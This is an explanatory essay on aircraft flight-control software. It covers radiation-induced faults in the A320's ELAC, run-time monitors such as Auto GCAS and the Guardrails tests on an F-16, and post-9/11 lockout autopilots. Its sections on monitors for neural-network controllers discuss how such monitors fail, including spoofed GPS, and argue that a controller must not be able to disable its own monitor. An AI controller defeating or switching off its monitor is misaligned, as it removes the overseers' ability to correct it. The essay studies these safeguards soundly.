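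On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320, was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark in clear, smooth air when it pitched down without a command from the crew. The suspected source was one of its two elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which normally control pitch. The BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025* reports that the pitch-down lasted four or five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The autopilot stayed engaged throughout, and the crew had no time to intervene.

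The aircraft lost only about 100 feet. But 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to preliminary text from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reproduced by the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). Some early coverage, including Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025), reported no injuries.

Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. It asked airlines to take immediate precautions, and regulators made them compulsory. Airlines had to replace L104, the ELACs' latest software, with the previous version before an affected aircraft could carry passengers again. On 1 December, Airbus (2025) reported that around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected and that fewer than 100 still needed the change. Most affected aircraft needed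 only a quick software update, but Fortune reported that about 1,000 older jets required new hardware. The US Federal Aviation Administration, in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), estimated three hours of work per aircraft.

Regulators acted so quickly because Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025), the notice to airlines, warned that in the worst case the elevator could move far enough to exceed the aircraft's structural capability. The software that might have caused this overload is also what stops a pilot from pulling more than 2.5 g.

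A high-energy particle that strikes a memory cell or processor can turn a 0 into a 1, an error engineers call a single event upset. Daniels, an engineer who has worked on Airbus landing gear software, explains the usual defences in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026). Airliners mainly rely on redundant channels, since a particle will normally corrupt only one of them. Error-correcting memory can repair a flipped bit, but it does not protect the processor's registers. For the A380's landing gear, Daniels' team also kept three copies of each critical value, one with every bit inverted, so that the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it from the others.

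A software update can therefore make a computer more vulnerable to radiation without any change in its hardware. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other channel did not check, and that its designers did not protect the critical data well enough. That would explain why returning to the old version was an acceptable fix.

The case for solar radiation as the cause is weaker than the case for radiation in general. The Belgian space-weather centre SIDC reports in *Single Event Upset* that no solar proton event was in progress on 30 October, and it considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system more plausible. A powerful solar storm arrived on 11 November, before the recall, and raised radiation at cruising altitude to nearly ten times its normal level. The industry newsletter Visual Approach notes in *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* that no ELAC is known to have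 pitched an aircraft down during that storm.

This absence is weak evidence, though. If the radiation had stayed at ten times its normal level for six hours, the fleet would have received only as much as it would in two and a half ordinary days. Only one such pitch-down is known from all the time that airlines flew with L104, so another was unlikely in those six hours.

A fault in the switchover between computers is another possibility. According to the BEA notice, which draws on information from the American authorities, the pitch-down likely occurred during a switchover from one ELAC to the other. Such a switchover should be smooth. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers suing JetBlue and Airbus allege the airline already knew of a recurring fault during these switchovers. No investigator has confirmed this. Both explanations could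 be true, because a flipped bit could have caused the fault that led to the switchover.

Official findings are more cautious than the manufacturer's first statement. The NTSB's preliminary text mentions a concern about ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. Its investigation was still open when Daniels wrote in May 2026. In July 2026, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still described the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor", again without mentioning radiation. A directive that orders airlines to replace a computer does not have to explain why it failed, so the omission is not a retraction. A particle strike remains plausible but unproven, as in the Qantas 72 case, where the ATSB had too little evidence to decide.

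### How the crews regained control

On these flights, with the possible exception of JetBlue 1230, the software followed its rules but used wrong data. What happened next varied from flight to flight.

| Flight | Suspected or known bad input | How the nose-down command ended |
|---|---|---|
| Qantas 72 | Spikes from one of three units | By itself, in under two seconds |
| Lufthansa 1829 | Two stuck sensors out of three | The crew switched off an air data unit |
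| Lion Air, the flight before the crash | One miscalibrated sensor | The crew cut power to the trim motor and trimmed by hand |
| Lion Air 610 | The same sensor | It kept returning until the crash |
| Ethiopian 302 | One failed sensor | The crew cut the power but could not trim by hand, and it returned when they restored power |
| JetBlue 1230 | Corrupted data in a flight control computer | The autopilot corrected it in four or five seconds |

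Crews regained control by removing power or data on only two of the six flights. On Qantas 72 and JetBlue 1230, the computers had injured people before anyone could have diagnosed the fault and reached for a switch, so no override could have prevented those injuries. Better checks inside the computers might have prevented them, and fastened seat belts would have prevented many.

When a false command persists, a switch is useful only if the crew know which one to use. The crew of Lufthansa 1829 had almost an hour to work this out, with advice from engineers, whereas Ethiopian 302 was in the air for only six minutes. Its crew found the right switches, but the hand wheel meant to replace the trim motor did not work at the speed and trim the aircraft had reached. Designers have to test a backup control in the conditions that the fault will create.

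Some anti-hijacking autopilot designs remove the crew's access to these switches, which would also prevent them from using the remedy that worked on the two flights. Software could do part of the crew's job. A reading that stays at exactly 4.2 degrees while an aircraft climbs, turns and accelerates is suspicious, and a computer can detect it without comparing it with other sensors.

### The accidents that never happened

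Investigators write reports about accidents and serious incidents, but they usually have nothing to investigate when the software stops a tired pilot from stalling and the aircraft lands on time. These flights therefore do not show that envelope protection does more harm than good.

A few such cases reach the public record. The BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed* (2014) describes how the crew of an Air France A321 approaching Paris in July 2012 did not notice that they were getting too slow. The stall protection activated, and the aircraft was not damaged. In January 2009, the captain of a US Airways A320 ditched in the Hudson River after birds had disabled both engines. The protection let him hold the stick fully back in the last moments without danger of stalling. Investigators recorded this because they were already examining the ditching.

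The A330 and A340 had flown 28 million hours when the ATSB reported on Qantas 72. If envelope protection had prevented one fatal stall in every million of those hours, it would have saved 28 airliners, but the public record would look much the same as if it had saved none.

Some wrongful interventions also go unnoticed, which biases the record the other way. The unit that failed on Qantas 72 had failed in the same way on the same aircraft two years earlier, without causing a dive. A false command that lasts half a second while everyone is strapped in might result in only a line in a maintenance log.

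The two A330 accidents, less than eight months apart, show roughly how much harm each kind of error can do. On Qantas 72, the computers accepted false data, which led to at least 119 injuries. On Air France 447, the computers rejected false data, and the flight ended in 228 deaths. Two accidents are too few to establish which error is worse on average. Airlines could get closer to an answer by counting how often protection activates in their routine flight recordings, but they would still have to judge how often the pilots would have lowered the nose themselves a second later.

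## Monitors that overrule an unsafe command and then give control back

Nobody knows how many stalls software has prevented in airliners. The crashes it has prevented in US Air Force fighters are easier to count, because some of the pilots were unconscious when the software took over. In 2016, a student in an F-16 passed out during a turn of more than 8 g, and his jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to under 4,400 feet within seconds. According to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, he was less than four seconds from death when the software rolled the jet upright, pulled up at 5 g and levelled off. His instructor, watching from another jet, could not tell whether the student had woken up. They found out only after the flight, from the cockpit display recording.

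The software was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is a run-time monitor. A run-time monitor is a simple, checked program that watches a pilot or a complex controller and replaces unsafe commands. Auto GCAS takes control from the pilot, flies a recovery and then gives control back, whereas airliner envelope protection limits what a pilot can command.

### The Simplex arrangement

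Engineers call the general design Simplex. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) describes it as a high-performance controller paired with a verified baseline controller that takes over when safety is at risk.

In normal conditions, the high-performance controller, which may be a person, flies the aircraft. Many times a second, the monitor calculates whether the backup controller could still save the aircraft if it took over at the next check instead of now. If so, the monitor passes the current command through unchanged. If not, it switches to the backup, which flies a thoroughly tested manoeuvre. Once the aircraft again has enough room to recover, the monitor returns control to the high-performance controller.

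Suppose an aircraft is diving at 200 metres per second, its pull-up uses 700 metres of height, and the monitor checks ten times a second, so the aircraft loses 20 metres between checks. At 730 metres, the pilot keeps control because the aircraft will still have 710 metres at the next check. The backup has to start at that next check, because waiting for another would leave only 690 metres, which is too little for the pull-up.

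The monitor only has to determine whether a recovery is still possible, not whether the pilot's plan is good. This is a much smaller problem, so engineers can check the monitor's program far more thoroughly than they could check a complete autopilot.

### Controllers that nobody can check in full

Such monitors are especially useful for neural networks. A network learns its behaviour from examples, so it has no written rules for an inspector to check, and it may respond badly to situations its training never covered. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) estimates that testing an autonomous control system by traditional methods might take hundreds of billions of hours. Manufacturers cannot test-fly even the one billion hours on which the airliner target is based.

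With a monitor in place, engineers can assume that the network may do anything, and verify the monitor, the switch and the backup instead of the network. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) allows for the learned component still behaving unexpectedly, and relies on the surrounding design to keep that behavior from affecting safety. The standards body ASTM has codified the approach in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), which offers it as an alternative to proving the complex part safe at the design stage. Its worked examples include a ground collision avoidance system and a machine-learning autopilot.

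These monitors are already needed. According to Military Embedded Systems' *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA*, DARPA, the American defence research agency, has begun flying a modified F-16 with an AI agent at the controls.

Simplex shifts the burden of proof from the network to the monitor. If the aircraft would crash whenever the monitor missed a bad command, the monitor has to meet the standard that the network could not. It also has to avoid taking over by mistake. Driscoll and colleagues found the same difficulty with a ground station that watches for a collapsed pilot.

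### An altitude floor in numbers

A monitor that waits until the last moment has to act violently. A control barrier function allows it to act earlier and more gently. The designer chooses a function *h* of the aircraft's state *x* (its position, speed, attitude and so on) that is negative whenever the aircraft is breaking a limit. The safe set is every state in which *h*(*x*) is at least 0. The filter then picks the command nearest to the pilot's for which

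d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*(*x*)

The left side is the rate of change of *h*, and α is a constant the designer sets. The inequality means that *h* may fall no faster than α times its current value, so the permitted rate of approach shrinks to zero as the aircraft nears the limit.

For an altitude floor, *h* can be the height above the floor. Suppose α is 0.1 per second and the filter can command vertical speed directly. At 500 metres above the floor, the fastest permitted descent is 50 metres per second, and at 100 metres it is 10. A pilot at 100 metres who asks for a descent of 5 metres per second gets it, and one who asks for 30 gets 10. The filter never alters a climb. A pilot who holds the fastest permitted descent from 500 metres reaches 100 metres after 16 seconds and 10 metres after another 23, but never reaches the floor.

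A larger α gives the pilot more freedom at first and requires a sharper correction later. With an α of 0.5, the limit at 100 metres would be 50 metres per second.

No real aircraft can change its vertical speed instantly. Suppose this aircraft can accelerate upwards at no more than 5 metres per second squared, about half a g more than it needs for level flight.

| Height above the floor | Fastest descent the filter permits | Height needed to stop that descent |
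|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 10 m/s | 10 m |
| 500 m | 50 m/s | 250 m |
| 1,000 m | 100 m/s | 1,000 m |
| 1,500 m | 150 m/s | 2,250 m |

At 1,500 metres, the filter would permit a dive that takes the aircraft below the floor regardless of any later command. The designer defined the safe set as every state above the floor, but in some of those states the aircraft is descending too fast to recover in time. The set has to contain only states from which the aircraft can recover, so *h* has to depend on speed as well as height. Engineers call a set control invariant if some controller can keep the aircraft inside it indefinitely.

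### Guardrails on a modified F-16

Calculating a control invariant set in advance is impractical for a system as complicated as an aircraft with limited controls. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system, Guardrails, that simulates a recovery during the flight. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft immediately began a level 180-degree turn. The value of *h* is the smallest margin to any limit along the predicted path or at its end. If *h* is positive, the aircraft is predicted to complete the turn without crossing a limit.

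Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup's, using a number λ that runs from 0, when the pilot has full control, to 1, when the backup does. If λ is 0.25, a pilot command of 0 g and a backup command of 2 g combine into a command of 0.5 g. As the margin shrinks, λ rises smoothly towards 1. Guardrails mixes commands because finding the one nearest to the pilot's would require calculating how *h* responds to a small change in every part of the aircraft's state, which is slow for a model of this size.

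This takes less computation, but λ depends only on the margin and not on the pilot's command. A pilot who turns away from a limit therefore still has his command diluted until the margin grows. In the altitude tests, the margin grew quickly.

In September 2024, the team flew Guardrails with the US Air Force Test Pilot School on the X-62 VISTA, an F-16 that Lockheed Martin modified to test autonomous flight software. A human pilot flew five flights covering 14 test points and tried to break the limits.

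| Limit | What the pilot tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | The load overshot the limit by fractions of a g |
| Floor at 18,700 feet, ceiling at 22,700 feet | Pushed against both | The aircraft stayed between them but bounced mildly near the limits |
| Geofence, a boundary on the map | Flew straight at it, then rolled towards it for about 25 seconds | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and did not cross it |
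| Geofence, floor and load together | Attacked the limits repeatedly for ten minutes | The fence and floor held, with slight overshoots in load |

During the altitude test, λ never reached 1, so the pilot always had some control. That partly explains the bouncing, because the pilot kept pushing down as the backup pushed up. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more authority near the limit, but they preferred to leave the pilot some control. At the geofence, λ stayed close to 1 while the pilot tried to roll into the forbidden area, so the pilot's commands had almost no effect. The pilot regained control when turning away.

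The pilot could also end a test by taking over, which the team calls a "pilot overtake". In one combined test of the fence and floor, a pilot overtake disengaged Guardrails about 40 seconds after it had begun to intervene. The team does not describe the control that triggers an overtake.

The system succeeded in all 14 tests, which shows that the method works on a full-sized jet, but not how reliably. A system that failed one attempt in five would still pass 14 independent tests about 4% of the time. The floor was also imaginary, set thousands of feet above the desert, so an error would have done no harm. The designers intend Guardrails for AI controllers too, but every command in these tests came from a person. A pilot who deliberately tries to exceed the limits is a reasonable substitute for a network that gives unsafe commands, but a network might also send rapid, erratic commands that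 no pilot would.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

Auto GCAS has a much longer record. According to US Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, controlled flight into terrain, in which an airworthy aircraft hits the ground, accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Air Force had a working system in the early 1990s but halted the programme. According to Shapiro, Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed that decision in 2003 and found the accident study behind it unusable because it did not relate the crashes to hours flown. When he added the flying hours, he found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because the pilot was incapacitated or reacted too slowly.

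The system predicts the aircraft's path from its GPS position and altitude and compares the path with a stored map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it waits until the last instant, then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 g. It returns control once the path is safe.

Its designers gave it three requirements in strict order of priority. First, it must do no harm, so it must not throw the aircraft out of control or exceed the limits of the airframe or the pilot. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, weapons delivery, air combat or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 2011) likewise ranks avoiding a nuisance warning above recovering the aircraft.

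This order makes sense because the system could intervene needlessly on any flight but is needed on very few. Suppose that one flight in 100,000 would hit the ground without the system, and that the system takes over needlessly on one flight in 1,000. Pilots would experience 100 false recoveries for every real one. A sudden 5 g pull in close formation could cause a collision, and pilots who had learned to distrust the system would turn it off and lose its protection.

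Before the system entered service, the Air Force Research Laboratory recorded 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real emergencies, the system probably fails less than about once in 550 recoveries.

The US Navy made a similar effort to avoid false alarms on its older F/A-18s. NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025) describes 64 test flights of a system that warns the pilot, levels the wings, pulls up and returns control. Test pilots used 16 of those flights to check that it would not activate needlessly over desert and mountains. According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*, the Navy will also fit Auto GCAS to its newer Super Hornets and Growlers.

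### Counting the rescues

The system has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the manufacturer's latest figures. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli subsidiary gave them when she announced a contract to equip Israel's F-16s, as JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, which may be an earlier count. Both pilot counts already exceed the ten lives that the Air Force once predicted the system would save over the F-16's remaining service life.

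For the F-22, a stealth fighter, the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves and Lockheed Martin only one, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*. Both count a 2020 incident over Alaska in which a disoriented pilot had banked to 135 degrees, well past vertical, and was flying nose-down at about 600 mph. The system took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and completed the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground.

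In 2016, by contrast, another F-22 pilot heard an alert over the Gulf of Mexico and pulled up himself. The Safety Center counts this as a save because he had not realised how low he was, but he might have noticed without the alert. The F-22's version also uses a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets, and does not follow the terrain. An aircraft that drops below that altitude might still have room to recover, so a recovery there is weaker evidence that the system prevented a crash.

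The strongest cases are those in which the pilot was unconscious. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who passed out over Nevada in January and July 2020, and neither would probably have woken in time. But judging the system as a whole would also require the number of needless recoveries and the number of crashes in which an aircraft was fitted with the system and it did not help.

### What a monitor cannot prevent

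A monitor depends on its sensors, and false data can cause it to act wrongly, as happened with the flight computers on Qantas 72. If Auto GCAS has the wrong position or an error in its map, it may fail to pull up for a hill or pull up needlessly over flat ground. The same fault can also disable both the monitor and other systems on the aircraft. Taiwan is fitting Auto GCAS to its F-16Vs, and its lawmakers pressed for faster installation after one of the jets disappeared in January 2026. But the air force said a computer failure could have caused the crash, according to the Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026). If so, a monitor that relied on the same computer might have failed too.

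The monitor's model of the aircraft can be wrong too. Guardrails treats the jet as a single point, ignores wind and assumes the wing always meets the air at an angle of zero. Singletary and colleagues attribute the load overshoots to their simplified model of how the aircraft responds to a command. The mathematical guarantee holds for the real jet only as far as the jet matches the model. Designers can add a margin for the difference, but the monitor then intervenes earlier and more often. Guardrails already activated further from the floor than its designers wanted.

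A model can also leave out a danger. In some of the VISTA tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and the team suggests limiting pitch and angle of attack to prevent this. Without these limits, a monitor could in principle keep an aircraft above its minimum altitude by pulling the nose up until the wing stalled.

Limits can conflict. Guardrails combines them by taking the smallest margin, but one backup manoeuvre still has to satisfy them all. Its level turn keeps the aircraft between the floor and the ceiling and takes it away from the fence. The load limit determines how tightly it can turn. In a level turn at 4 g, the aircraft can bank to about 75 degrees, and at 200 metres per second the radius is about 1,050 metres. At 2 g, the bank is 60 degrees and the radius about 2,350 metres. An aircraft flying straight at the fence from 1,500 metres away can therefore turn in time with a 4 g limit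 but not with a 2 g limit. With the 2 g limit, the designer has to decide beforehand whether the aircraft should exceed the pilot's load limit, leave its altitude band or cross the fence, because the software cannot satisfy every limit.

Sometimes no manoeuvre can save the aircraft. The guarantee behind Guardrails depends on the aircraft starting inside the safe set, and an engine failure or a strong gust can push it out. Swihart and colleagues count among ground collisions those that a pilot can no longer avoid after flying into a box canyon or manoeuvring with too little height or speed. The older F/A-18s have manual throttles, so their system can pull the nose up but cannot add thrust. A monitor can prevent such cases only by acting earlier, while a way out still exists, which means interfering more.

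Even a monitor that works perfectly may not prevent a flight from failing. Tsai and Hariri simulated a driverless car whose planner issued faulty commands, such as skipping a required checkpoint or choosing a route too long for the remaining fuel. A conventional Simplex monitor detected none of these faults, because each command was safe at the time. The car completed 44% of its missions, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted whether the mission could still succeed raised this to 73%. These results come from simulated roads, but running out of fuel is more serious for an aircraft, which cannot stop and wait.

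Returning control, the last step of the Simplex arrangement, causes a related problem when no person is aboard. An F-16 pilot who wakes up after a recovery will normally fly home, but a faulty network may repeat the command that caused the trouble, and the monitor will correct it each time until the fuel runs out. The aircraft eventually needs a backup that can land it.

### Who may switch the monitor off

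Auto GCAS locks the pilot out of roll and yaw during a recovery because tests showed how dangerous a brief or slight intervention could be. Mark Skoog, who worked on the system at NASA, is quoted by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, as saying that even a slight input in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below its minimum altitude, and that an override lasting 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet. The pilot can still pull up harder, as the student did in 2016 when he regained consciousness, and can cancel the recovery completely by pressing a paddle switch on the stick or pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force.

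The pilot keeps final authority but cannot steer the recovery sideways. This lockout blocks the confused corrections a disoriented pilot is likely to make, and an unconscious pilot is unlikely to press the switch that cancels the recovery. A pilot who judges that the system is wrong can still cancel the recovery with one deliberate action, but if he is mistaken, doing so can kill him. The system reduces that risk by waiting to act until so little time remains that a pilot who intended to pull up would normally have started.

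A learned controller should not be able to switch off its own monitor. If it could, the engineers would have to prove that it never would, and they added the monitor because they could not prove such things about the controller. Someone else has to hold the switch, and it has to be on a circuit that the controller cannot reach.

A pilot aboard can have the authority to stop an automatic recovery, as on the VISTA. On an aircraft with no pilot, that authority would have to go to an operator on the ground, who could seldom judge a last-second recovery in time to stop it. The operator could still intervene if a false recovery kept repeating, provided the command reached the aircraft.

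## Autopilots designed to lock out everyone on board

An F-16 pilot can cancel an automatic recovery by pressing a paddle switch. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several inventors proposed systems for airliners with no such switch, because the person in the cockpit might be a hijacker. The hijackers that day flew the aircraft themselves, and an autopilot they could disconnect would not have stopped them.

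Salon's *A no-fly zone for terrorism* reports that on 27 September President George W. Bush promised the government would look into technology that would let air traffic controllers take over a distressed aircraft and land it by remote control. According to Space Daily's *Keeping Hijacked Planes At Bay* (2003), Northrop Grumman suggested fitting airliners with the electronics of its pilotless Global Hawk for the same purpose. Boeing and Raytheon patented systems in which the airliner would mostly fly itself to a safe landing. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to leave the pilot in control except near places where a crash would do the most harm.

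### Boeing's uninterruptible autopilot

Boeing's patent *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel* describes an autopilot mode that nobody on board can disengage once it has started. Boeing applied for the patent on 19 February 2003 and received it on 28 November 2006.

The autopilot can start in three ways. The crew can press a button or switch. A sensor near the cockpit door can start the autopilot when someone forces the door or pounds on it repeatedly, provided the force exceeds a set minimum. People on the ground can start it over a radio or satellite link if they conclude that the aircraft is in danger. Possible ground stations listed in the patent include airline offices, airports, the FBI and the CIA.

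A processor then moves two switches. The first disconnects the cockpit controls from the flight control computer, so moving the stick has no effect. The second reroutes the autopilot's power through circuit breakers that nobody on board can reach. Normally, the crew can reach the breakers and could shut the autopilot down by pulling one. A battery can take over if the main supply fails. The Canadian version of the patent, also titled *System and method for automatically controlling a path of travel*, includes this inaccessible supply in its definition of the invention.

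A breaker in the new circuit can still cut the current automatically if a fault threatens to start a fire. But the crew can no longer cut it themselves, so they can't recover from false commands as other crews did, by removing power or data.

The flight path can come from the ground, from a plan stored on board, or from software that calculates a route using GPS or inertial navigation. The aircraft might avoid populated areas, circle in a holding pattern, or land by itself at a chosen site such as a military airfield. It also alerts ground stations and can warn nearby aircraft to keep clear.

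In one version, only a trained ground crew can restore the controls, after the aircraft has landed and the threat is over. Another version lets authorised officials release the controls remotely during the flight, once they confirm the aircraft is secure.

That second version weakens the main argument for the design. Boeing's inventors reasoned that pilots behind a bulletproof door may still open it if hijackers start hurting passengers, and that an air marshal may hold back for the same reason. Threatening the people on board achieves nothing if none of them can return the controls, but hijackers can direct their threats at an official on the ground who can. Without a remote release, however, a healthy crew locked out by mistake stays locked out until landing.

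Driscoll and colleagues describe a commuter flight that shows how such a mistake could happen. A broken latch trapped the captain in the lavatory. He shouted for a passenger to tell the cockpit, and the passenger banged on the door and yelled an explanation in a thick Middle Eastern accent. The people inside would not open it and radioed that they might be facing a hijacking. The captain eventually broke down the lavatory door, and the flight continued normally. On an aircraft with Boeing's system, the banging could have tripped the door sensor, and the radio message could have prompted someone on the ground to take over.

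Ed Badolato, a security consultant, told Salon that the United States had 35,000 flights a day, which is nearly 13 million a year. A system that locked out a healthy crew on one flight in a million would do so about 13 times a year. Most of those aircraft would presumably land safely, but their crews could not deal with an engine failure or a storm on the way.

### Raytheon's ground stations

Raytheon had filed a similar patent three months before Boeing. Langston (2004), *Method and apparatus for providing an aircraft emergency safety control system*, leaves the decision to operators at ground stations that monitor every flight. Computers there compare each aircraft's path with its flight plan and check for hijacking codes from its transponder, the device that identifies it to radar. The stations also receive sound and video from the cockpit and cabin. When the software flags a flight as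 suspicious, an operator reviews the evidence and can take over only if at least one other operator agrees.

In one version, the people who issue the command must authenticate themselves. The command travels over an encrypted link so an illegitimate station cannot take control, and the aircraft acknowledges the command before the final transfer of control. Langston included these checks because hijackers who knew about the link might try to use it as a "back door". The checks improve integrity but reduce availability, since a missing operator or a lost acknowledgement could prevent a genuine rescue. Boeing's patent allows any known method of communication and suggests either a dedicated transmitter or priority for these messages on a shared one.

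After a takeover, Raytheon's operators would normally load instructions into the aircraft's navigation system, such as an altitude, a heading and a destination, and the onboard computers would fly the aircraft, rather than the operators flying it by remote control. This needs a relatively low data rate and uses equipment that most airliners already carry for landing in very poor visibility, although designers might have to add automatic control of the landing gear, flaps and spoilers.

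Small aircraft rarely have such equipment, and a complete automatic landing system could cost far more than the aircraft. For crop dusters and other light aircraft, Langston suggests cheaper measures such as an emergency engine shut-off or locks on the controls. These might stop an attack but would not land the aircraft safely, and Langston concedes that all of them carry safety risks.

### Soft Walls

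Lee's proposal, Soft Walls, would interfere only near forbidden airspace, so a pilot on a normal route would not notice it. The aircraft would carry a three-dimensional map of no-fly zones around places such as lower Manhattan or a nuclear power plant, and would check its position against the map using GPS and gyroscopes.

According to VOA News' *Reseachers Developing High-Tech Measures Against Airliner Terror Attacks*, Lee started from ground-proximity warning systems, which already track an aircraft's position, speed and altitude and warn the pilot of hazards ahead. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, additional software could also reject commands that would steer the aircraft into those hazards.

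As the aircraft nears a zone, the software adds a bias to the pilot's command to steer the plane away. The bias starts small and grows until the pilot cannot counteract it. Suppose the zone is on the left and the pilot can command a bank of at most 30 degrees.

| Bias away from the zone | Result if the pilot holds full left | Result if the pilot lets go |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30° bank to the left | Wings level |
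| 10° | 20° bank to the left | 10° bank to the right |
| 20° | 10° bank to the left | 20° bank to the right |
| 30° | Wings level | 30° bank to the right |

Lee described the situation in the last row to New Scientist, whose report Space Daily carried. The pilot is turning left as hard as the aircraft seems to allow, but it flies straight on. If the aircraft is still heading for the zone at that point, the bias has to keep growing. At 60 degrees, the bias would force a 30-degree bank to the right against a full left command. The bias helps a pilot who turns away from the zone, whereas Guardrails, the system tested on the modified F-16, can weaken that pilot's command.

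The bias also has to begin early enough for the aircraft to turn before it reaches the zone. At 200 metres per second and 30 degrees of bank, an airliner flying straight at a zone needs about 7 kilometres to turn parallel to the boundary. At 70 metres per second, roughly landing speed, it needs less than 1 kilometre. The software therefore has to account for speed, because a margin set for the faster aircraft would block normal approaches to airports near city centres.

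Lee wanted the system to work entirely on board. A radio link would introduce a delay, and hijackers could jam it, break into it or have accomplices at the ground station. He ruled out a cockpit override because a hijacker could use it, and told Salon that "it doesn't work if there is an off switch". In his white paper on the design, he thought an override from the ground might be feasible, but it would bring back the problem of securing the radio link, and the person authorising the override would be another weak point.

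### Simulations and one reported flight

Lee's team developed the control algorithms and did some testing. *SOFT WALLS IMPLEMENTED THROUGH THE PTOLEMY II/FLIGHT SIMULATOR* (Ahmadi, 2003) covers a version built with Ptolemy II, Berkeley's software for modelling control systems. Lee said that no pure software simulation would convince a pilot. Boeing, which was collaborating with him, asked the Pentagon for money to evaluate the algorithms in high-fidelity simulators and, according to Flight International, eventually in aircraft.

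There is little evidence of a flight trial. According to a reader's summary in Slashdot's *Automagic No-Fly-Zone Enforcement*, ABC News rode along with a working Honeywell prototype that kept a Beechcraft from hitting a mountain. If the summary is accurate, the basic idea worked at least once on a real aircraft. But a television demonstration is an easy test for a system meant to stop someone determined to crash, and the summary omits how many attempts were made and whether the pilot fought the controls.

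### Emergencies, maps and jammers

An aircraft in trouble may need to cross a forbidden zone. Lee answered that no emergency could justify landing on Fifth Avenue, and that losing the aircraft and everyone aboard would be better. This argument is persuasive for a crowded avenue but less so for a quiet road, where a forced landing might save the passengers and endanger few others. Someone would also have to decide which neighbourhoods deserved a forbidden zone, and Salon predicted that communities would lobby for protection while poorer areas went without. Lee agreed that where to place the zones was partly a political, military and ethical question.

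The US Airways ditching in the Hudson River shows how much a zone's exact boundary would matter. A zone over Manhattan that extended across the river beside it would have pushed the aircraft away from the water, and an aircraft without power cannot regain the height it loses in a turn. Even a zone that stopped at the riverbank might have interfered, because the bias begins outside the boundary.

Lee himself raised a related problem. If an engine caught fire near a zone, the software might send that engine more fuel to steer clear, whereas a pilot would give it less.

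An error in the map would be harder to deal with. A missing zone would leave a building unprotected, and a misplaced one could keep an aircraft away from its runway. Redundant computers would not help if they all used the same map. With no override or radio link, nobody could correct the error during the flight. Lee does not seem to have answered this objection publicly.

Lee acknowledged that a passenger with a suitable radio could jam GPS, and proposed falling back on gyroscopes and airport beacons. These backups help only while they are accurate, and inertial navigation drifts over time. If the system shuts down when it can no longer determine its position, a jammer becomes the off switch that Lee wanted to avoid. If it stays on, it may steer a healthy aircraft away from a zone that is actually miles off. False GPS signals could be worse than jamming, because the system might not detect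 that anything was wrong. Space Daily's claim that Soft Walls would be "immune to hacking" is therefore too strong, because the system would still rely on radio signals to determine its position, even though it would accept no commands by radio.

Many pilots disliked the idea on principle. One airline pilot told Salon that he could accept software that prevented stalls but not an aircraft that took control of navigation. Duane Woerth, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, told VOA News that pilots and engineers have to assume that any component will eventually fail at the worst moment, and that the crew must be able to overcome the failure.

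Lee replied that people are less reliable than computers and that computers had made cars safer. According to the project's FAQ, which a user copied into the forum thread *Soft Walls. or Who's flying the airplane?*, restricted control is better than being shot down, and Soft Walls would leave pilots more authority than a forced landing or control from the ground.

That comparison is fair but limited, because fighters shoot down airliners extremely rarely, whereas Soft Walls would run on every flight. Lee's point about reliability does not answer Woerth either. Even if computers made fewer mistakes than pilots on average, the crew would still need a way to survive the mistakes computers did make.

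### What a person on board could still switch off

Langston thought it relatively simple to stop a hijacker from steering the aircraft. Keeping it flying safely afterwards is harder, because someone in the cockpit can still shut down the engines, reduce the fuel flow or cut the electrical power. Langston therefore proposed also disabling those controls, along with cabin pressure, but admitted that the switches and circuit breakers would be hard to protect.

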